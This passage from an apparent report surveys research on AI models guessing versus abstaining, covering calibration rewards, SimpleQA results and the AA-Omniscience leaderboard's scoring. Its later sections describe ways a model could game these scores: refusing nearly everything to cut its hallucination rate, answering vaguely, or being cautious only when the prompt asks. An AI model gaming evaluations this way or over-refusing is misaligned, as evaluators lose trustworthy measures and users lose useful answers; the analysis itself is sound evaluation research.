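|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
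| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Rewarding honest confidence reduced accuracy by 0.9 points on the trained task and did not reduce it on the others. The ordinary reward lowered the calibration error on the trained task, probably because the model stayed very confident while getting more answers right. On other tasks, the model's accuracy hardly changed and its calibration got worse.

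Even with the Brier term, the model's error on unfamiliar tasks was large, at 0.21, and it sometimes assigned high confidence to several contradictory answers. A version first trained on 500 worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty was better calibrated after further training on mathematics, but its accuracy on other subjects dropped to 43.8%, from 47.8% before any training.

Prompting alone helped much less. Damani and colleagues told the model trained on the ordinary reward to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, but its calibration error on the trained task fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

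### Stating the reward in the prompt

If models can already weigh risks, stating the penalty for an error should be enough to make them abstain when they are likely to be wrong. Mohamadi and colleagues gave 11 leading models three established exams and stated a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got over 10% wrong. With a penalty of 100, they would have scored far higher by abstaining on every question. The models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment responded more to stated penalties, possibly because ignorance of an obscure fact is easier to detect than inability to solve a mathematics problem.

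In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) had more success by offering points for abstaining. Their prompt promised 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know", which sets the confidence threshold for answering at 70%. It also asked for the model's confidence and listed five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. On a test weighted towards obscure subjects, the share of questions GPT-5 mini answered fell from 97% to 56%, and the share of those answers that were wrong fell from 53% to 36%.

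Zong and colleagues then made the model guess on the questions it had declined. It had abstained on 64% of the questions it would have got wrong and 19% of those it would have got right. A simpler method did slightly better for this model. Keeping the same number of answers as before, but choosing those with the highest stated confidence, left 32% of them wrong.

GPT-5 mini responded to the prompt without calculating whether answering or abstaining would score better. In a version without the five principles, raising the penalty from 1 to 100 should have made it answer only when more than 99% sure, but the share of wrong answers hardly changed, going from 41.8% to 42.5%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 points cut that share to 28.5%. Since a right answer earned only 1 point, the model should then have stopped answering, but it still gave about two thirds of the answers it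 would have got right.

A model that responded to the incentives themselves would have behaved the same under a penalty for errors as under an equivalent reward for abstaining. Prompts can bring out some caution that a trained model doesn't show by default, but how much depends on the wording.

### Different laboratories, same leaderboards

These experiments show the effects of a given reward, but not why a company would choose one that favours guessing. Companies publish very little about this. In OpenAI's summary of its research, Kalai and colleagues warned that unless the main scoreboards change, "models will keep learning to guess". That is a prediction about the industry, not a record of any decision at OpenAI.

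In the best-documented decisions, about Llama 4 and the flattering update to GPT-4o, Meta and OpenAI followed people's preferences rather than exam scores. No comparable account shows a company rejecting a cautious model because its exam score was too low.

Leaderboards can influence training even when developers are not trying to rank higher, because developers can train on the leaderboards' questions. A developer who needs thousands of problems with an answer key will naturally take them from existing tests, and also adopt the tests' practice of marking each answer right or wrong. Shi and colleagues' training problems included some from Omni-MATH, one of the tests on the HELM Capabilities leaderboard.

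Comparing companies gives another kind of evidence. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) reprints the results OpenAI published with SimpleQA in 2024. The last column here is calculated from the others.

| Model | Developer | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | Right when attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | OpenAI | 8.6% | 90.5% | 0.9% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 38.6% |
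| o1-preview | OpenAI | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | 47.0% |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 8.1% | 63.4% | 28.5% | 11.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 44.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 23.5% | 36.9% | 39.6% | 38.9% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Anthropic | 5.7% | 19.3% | 75.0% | 22.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Anthropic | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | 20.6% |

Every Anthropic model declined to answer more often than every OpenAI model. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each got about 39% of the questions they answered right, but GPT-4o declined 1% of the questions and Claude 3 Opus declined 40%. The two companies sold to similar customers and reported scores on many of the same exams.

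These two companies faced the same leaderboards, so leaderboards alone can't explain why their models guess at different rates. Something inside each company must have mattered too, such as its training data, its rewards or its view of what an assistant should do. The leaderboards could still have pushed both companies towards guessing, without making their models guess equally often.

Differences among OpenAI's models support the same point. Its two smallest models in the table had similarly low accuracy, but o1-mini declined to answer 28.5% of the questions and GPT-4o-mini almost none. The o1 models were OpenAI's first reasoning models, so in this comparison the reasoning model abstained more, the opposite of the pattern in AbstentionBench. The later GPT-5-mini declined to answer most SimpleQA questions, although popular exams still gave no credit for abstaining.

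The comparison has weaknesses. OpenAI wrote the test and ran it on its rival's models, and a grader had to decide from free text whether a model had attempted an answer. The models also differed in size and knowledge. These problems could shift the figures by some points but are unlikely to explain a gap as large as that between GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus.

### A synthesis from September 2026

Ravikumar argues that three separate lines of research point to the same missing ability, declining when there is good reason to. In the first, reinforcement learning on mathematics problems made models more likely to call software tools they didn't have. In the second, a program flagged sensitive passages in a model's text, and GPT-5 rewrote them usefully while smaller models just cut them. The third is a theorem by Bastounis and colleagues (2024) that a system that always answers, and that treats different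 wordings of a problem consistently, must be wrong infinitely often on some kinds of problem. A system can avoid this only by computing, in effect, when to say "I don't know".

The paper contains no new experiment or proof. It is useful for bringing scattered work together and for recalculating the SimpleQA scores with penalties for wrong answers. When each wrong answer loses one point, GPT-4o falls from second place to sixth, and every model scores below a model that never answers.

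The three findings are too loosely related to support the argument. A model that rewrites a sensitive passage is following a policy and may know the facts. Ravikumar concedes this, and also that the theorem doesn't apply directly to current models. The findings still show that declining would have helped in several different situations, but not that those situations share a cause.

Ravikumar also claims that benchmark reform is necessary, though not sufficient, to close the gap the theorem identifies. TruthRL makes this hard to accept for ordinary factual errors, because it cut them by more than half while the public benchmarks stayed the same. Ravikumar offers to withdraw the claim if post-training alone brings errors below 10% on a suitable test of abstention. Stating this condition is useful, but it is a strict one, because training could remove most confident errors without any change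 to leaderboards and still not meet it.

### Who chose the reward?

The experiments separate the effects of pretraining from those of the reward fairly well, at least in small models. Miao and Kearns's models had no reward at all and still invented facts, so pretraining alone is enough to produce such errors. But those models had no way to abstain, so their errors don't explain why a finished chatbot, which can abstain, so often doesn't. TruthRL fills part of that gap by showing that a developer can reduce the errors without changing pretraining. It is uncertain how far this holds for the largest commercial models, because their developers rarely publish a comparison in which only the reward changed.

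Separating the effect of the reward from the influence of the research community is much harder. A company that uses right-or-wrong rewards may be trying to climb a leaderboard, or it may have copied a published method, run short of unanswerable questions, or decided that its customers dislike refusals. Any of these reasons would produce the same model. Comparing companies shows that leaderboards don't decide everything, but not how much they contribute.

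A better test would be to change the scoring rule of an important leaderboard and watch what developers do. The air-travel evaluations came close to this in 1993, when the extra penalty for wrong answers ended and BBN's system almost stopped abstaining. But BBN was building a system for that one test, and its sponsor had set the rules. A company that sells a chatbot to millions of people has many other reasons for what it does and can choose from dozens of leaderboards.

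## Leaderboards that count wrong answers against a model, 2025 to 2026

In late 2025, Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that deducts a point for each wrong answer. The company later added the results to its Intelligence Index, an influential ranking of models. It justified the penalty by arguing in its announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), that major tests encourage models "(and the labs training them) to attempt every question".

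### How the test works

AA-Omniscience began with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, ranging from taxation to software libraries. A program wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed ambiguous ones (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). It narrowed one question, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?", by specifying a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The researchers also tried the questions on leading models to make sure the questions were hard enough.

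Models answer from memory, without a search engine. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident, because declining is better than being wrong. This instruction is close to an open rubric, but it doesn't state how many points are at stake.

Another language model grades the replies. One question asks for the heating value of a type of coal coke, and the answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. A reply of "25" counts as partially correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and an admission of uncertainty as not attempted. Artificial Analysis then calculates two figures besides plain accuracy:

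net score = 100 × (right − wrong)/(all questions)

hallucination rate = wrong/(wrong + partially correct + not attempted).

The net score uses the same penalty as the air-travel tests of 1991, so the break-even threshold is again 50%.

The hallucination rate is a model's wrong answers divided by all the questions it failed to get right, including those it left blank. It is easy to misread as the share of the model's answers that were wrong. A model with 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones has a rate of 100%, while one with 10 right answers, 45 wrong ones and 45 blanks has a rate of 50%, although most of the answers it gave were wrong.

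### A year of scores

At launch, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, followed by GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. GPT-5 got more questions right than Claude 4.1 Opus, but it got so many wrong that its net score was about −10.

Artificial Analysis reported that by April 2026, GPT-5.5 led on accuracy with 57%. bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 at the Top of the AI Rankings* (2026) put its hallucination rate at 86%, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 must therefore have answered about 37% of the questions wrong, for a net score of about 20. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 26, according to a newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko.

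Version 1.1 followed in October 2026, with 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy or that it had made public, and added new ones. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Claude Fable 5.1 first for accuracy and Gemini 4 Carbon first for net score.

The table includes some figures calculated from the published ones, so they are approximate and may not add up to 100%.

| Date | Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partially correct | Hallucination rate | Net score |
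|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% | 5 |
| November 2025 | GPT-5 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 20% | 35% | 36% | 26 |
| Late 2026, version 1.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Late 2026, version 1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

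Most models scored lower on version 1.1 than on the original questions, so the table probably understates how much the best models improved. Artificial Analysis also switched to a different grading model in August 2026, but it found that this and other small changes shifted most models' scores on the full index by less than a point.

In the last two rows, Claude Fable 5.1 got about 9 more answers right per 100 questions than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also about 17 more wrong. Their ranking therefore depends on the metric, and Gemini 4 Carbon comes out ahead if each wrong answer loses more than 0.54 points.

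Although Gemini 4 Carbon leads, Claude Fable 5.1 has probably learned more of these facts, but is worse at declining to answer when it hasn't learned one. To match Claude's accuracy, Gemini would have to guess correctly on about a quarter of the questions it declined or only partly answered. When researchers told GPT-5-mini to guess on SimpleQA, only about 9% of its extra answers were right.

### Fifteen points of the Intelligence Index

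Artificial Analysis (2026) gives AA-Omniscience 15% of the weight in version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis had given it 12%. The index doesn't use the net score. Instead, accuracy is worth up to 10 points out of 100 and a low hallucination rate up to 5:

index points = 10 × accuracy + 5 × (1 − hallucination rate).

Suppose a model knows the answers to half the questions and has a one-in-ten chance of guessing each of the others.

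| Policy | Right | Wrong | Points for accuracy | Points for not hallucinating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess when unsure | 55% | 45% | 5.5 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Decline when unsure | 50% | 0% | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| Decline everything | 0% | 0% | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Guessing gains a model half a point for accuracy but loses it all five points for not hallucinating, because every failure is now a wrong answer. If all 15 points were for accuracy, the model that guesses would win by 8.25 to 7.5.

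By the same formula, Gemini 4 Carbon earns about 10.3 points and Claude Fable 5.1 about 8.4. If all 15 points were for accuracy, Claude Fable 5.1 would lead 10.2 to 8.8. Differences of this size can change the order at the top of the index, where Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra 58 to 57 when version 5.0 came out.

The formula can also penalise a right answer. Out of 100 questions, Claude Fable 5.1 gets about 68 right and 22 wrong, and leaves 10 blank or partly answered. If it replaced one blank with a right answer, the higher accuracy would add 0.10 points to its score. But wrong answers would then make up 22 of its 31 failures instead of 22 of 32, and the higher hallucination rate would subtract 0.11 points. The net score doesn't have this flaw, since the extra right answer would raise it by a full point.

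### The other 85 points

The rest of the index mostly tests practical work. When Artificial Analysis shifted the index toward such work in January 2026, VentureBeat quoted a researcher as saying that intelligence was being measured "less by recall and more by economically useful action". The table shows how Artificial Analysis scores the other eight tests.

| Test | Weight | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|
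| AA-Briefcase | 15% | Business documents that do well in comparisons with other models' work |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Code changes that pass tests and a review, with zero for failing any essential check |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Research tasks that pass automatic tests |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Computer tasks that pass automatic tests |
| CritPt v2, hard questions | 10% | Right answers to physics research problems |
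| HLE-Diamond | 10% | Right answers to specialists' questions |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Completed office tasks, with zero for breaking a safety rule |
| GDP.pdf | 5% | Answers about long documents that meet every criterion |

On every test except AA-Briefcase, the lowest score for a task is zero, and a model that does nothing also gets zero, so a model loses no points by trying a task it will probably fail. On AutomationBench-AA and FrontierCode, a reckless attempt can lose credit that a careful one would have earned, but neither test scores a harmful attempt below no attempt. AA-Briefcase compares documents, so a model may lose points for a false claim if the graders notice it, but a model that submitted nothing would be very unlikely to win a comparison.

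Artificial Analysis defends this difference in its launch announcement, arguing that models should never make up facts but that an attempt that may fail can be useful in other tasks, such as writing new software. This is reasonable when a programmer can test the result, but less convincing for a business report, where the reader may have no quick way to check an invented figure.

Harvey LAB-AA, one of the company's tests outside the index, deals with this problem more directly. It checks legal work against its source documents and gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if the work meets every other requirement. The penalty is again the loss of all credit, so a model that invents something scores no worse than one that does nothing.

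The 5% for not hallucinating can still outweigh the incentive to guess elsewhere. Suppose the model in the worked example knows as much about the questions in HLE-Diamond, and declines there too when it is unsure. It loses five percentage points of accuracy there, or half an index point, but gains 4.5 points on AA-Omniscience, so declining still raises its overall score. A developer could score even higher with a model that declines when the prompt asks for caution and guesses otherwise.

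### Did developers respond?

Developers watch these rankings. In a June 2026 talk reproduced in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape* (2026), a co-founder of Artificial Analysis said that Nvidia, Anthropic and Google had all mentioned his company at recent launches. But the one benchmark he named was GDPval-AA, which tests practical work. Anthropic also reported a net score in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, its published report on the model's testing. A company that reports such a score has some reason to improve it, but it may also be reporting a strength it already had.

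Anthropic's models were relatively cautious before AA-Omniscience existed. In 2024 they declined far more SimpleQA questions than OpenAI's models did, and they had the three lowest hallucination rates when AA-Omniscience launched. The new leaderboard can't have caused this caution, although its scoring rewarded it.

A higher net score is poor evidence of greater caution. Between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, the net score rose by about 30 points while the hallucination rate rose from 81% to 86%. GPT-5.5 answered more questions correctly, but when it lacked the right answer, it was slightly more likely than GPT-5 to give a wrong one. The net score makes the gain in correct answers look large because replacing a wrong answer with a right one counts for two points.

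Google's models changed most. At launch, Gemini 2.5 Pro's hallucination rate was more than three times Claude 4.5 Haiku's 26%. A year later, Gemini 4 Carbon's was 11% and Gemini 4 Argon's was 4%, the lowest on the leaderboard. Greater knowledge is unlikely to explain a fall of that size, because a model that learned more facts but still guessed at the rest would keep a high rate. Google must have changed something that affects when its models answer.

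The leaderboard may have prompted that change, but there are other possible causes. Kalai and colleagues had published their argument two months before the launch, and researchers were developing training rewards that made models abstain more. Customers may have complained about invented facts. The newer models may also be better at following instructions, including the instruction to answer only when confident. The researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) warns that you can't tell from a difference in index scores which design choice produced it, since training data, post-training and reasoning settings all affect the result. He also points out that scores from different versions of the index may differ because the tests changed.

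The companies' hallucination rates moved in different directions, which suggests that the leaderboard was not the main influence on them. By April 2026, OpenAI's leading model had a higher rate than its predecessor, while Anthropic's rate fell between Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude Opus 4.7. On the harder questions of version 1.1, however, Claude Fable 5.1 had a rate of about 69%. The companies may still converge, since a year is a short time to retrain models for a new test.

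### New ways to raise the score

A penalty for wrong answers can encourage refusal. A model that declined every question would have a net score of 0, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge would have ranked it fourth out of 36 at launch. They considered the problem rare in practice, because the model that declined most often still attempted 42% of the questions and the next attempted 65%. The problem also shrank as scores rose, since 0 is now far below the top scores.

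The hallucination rate is much easier to lower by refusing. In one set of results from Artificial Analysis, the very small MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model of that size is unlikely to know many specialist facts, so it must have declined or only partly answered almost every question it did not get right. Its developers may not have intended this, but a customer who chose a model by hallucination rate alone would get one that was hardly ever useful.

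Combining the hallucination rate with accuracy reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In the worked example, a model that declined every question scored 5 index points, only half a point less than one that could answer half the questions and guessed at the rest. Gemini 4 Argon had a 4% hallucination rate but wasn't among the top three on net score, so it must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly. It may have been able to answer fewer questions than its rivals, or it may have declined some it could have answered.

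A model can also avoid the penalty by answering vaguely. A partially correct answer counts the same as a blank in the net score and gives a lower hallucination rate than a wrong answer would. A model that is uncertain whether a figure is 24.8 or 25.3 therefore risks less by answering "25". A careful person might do the same, as long as the reader can tell that the number is approximate.

Developers could also train on the questions. Artificial Analysis initially published 600 of them to help laboratories build more reliable models. When it compared 86 models on public and private questions in October 2026, their net scores differed by only 0.2 points on average, so there was little sign that developers had gained from seeing the public ones. The company has nevertheless increased the share of the index based on questions or answers that developers can't see, doubling it to 40% in September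 2026 and raising it to 60% in version 5.0.

Keeping test questions secret prevents models from memorising them, but developers can still train for the scoring rule. Nathan Lambert (2026) writes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, "Hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard." As with open rubrics, a model could learn to be cautious only when the prompt asks for it. Running the AA-Omniscience questions with and without that instruction would test for this.

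### Options to decline, repeated questions and human judges

Another new reliability test, the Decision Index from Artificial Analysis, includes multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam with an added option to decline, which MMLU never had. This option is simple to add to an existing exam, but it rewards caution only if declining scores higher than a wrong answer. The index also includes a version of AA-Omniscience and a test of whether a model keeps to its decision when the options are reordered or reworded, or the question is negated.

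*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, tested whether models answer easy questions consistently. It required a model's failure to look absurd to an ordinary person. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 prompts in families of four, and its main score credits a family only if the model succeeds consistently across repeated attempts and related versions.

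The five best of 18 models got between 96% and 98% of single attempts right, but passed only 85.8% of families on average. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led with 92.4%. Some drop was inevitable, because a model that is right 97% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues had also chosen questions that at least one of five leading models had already answered wrongly.

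Requiring consistency makes lucky guesses nearly worthless, because a guess with a one-in-four chance of being right succeeds four times in a row only 0.4% of the time. It doesn't reward declining to answer, since a model that declined would presumably fail the family too. That matters less here than on AA-Omniscience, because most people can do these tasks and a good model should rarely need to decline them. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. A model may not detect that it has misread a picture, and longer reasoning helped much less with these errors than with text.

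*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, assessed the answers chatbots give to the public. Staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and marked responses to 22 of the questions by hand. Four of their five criteria were factual accuracy, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The fifth covered whether a chatbot communicated uncertainty, cited good sources and acknowledged its limits.

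Many of the answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive political questions. But some presented outdated information as current. Several also gave one nation's rules as if they applied across the UK, when the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Such a reply might match an answer key for England but mislead a reader in Scotland. Full Fact's markers could count the missing caveat as a fault, but they had to read the replies to do so, which is much slower than checking 3,000 short answers by machine.
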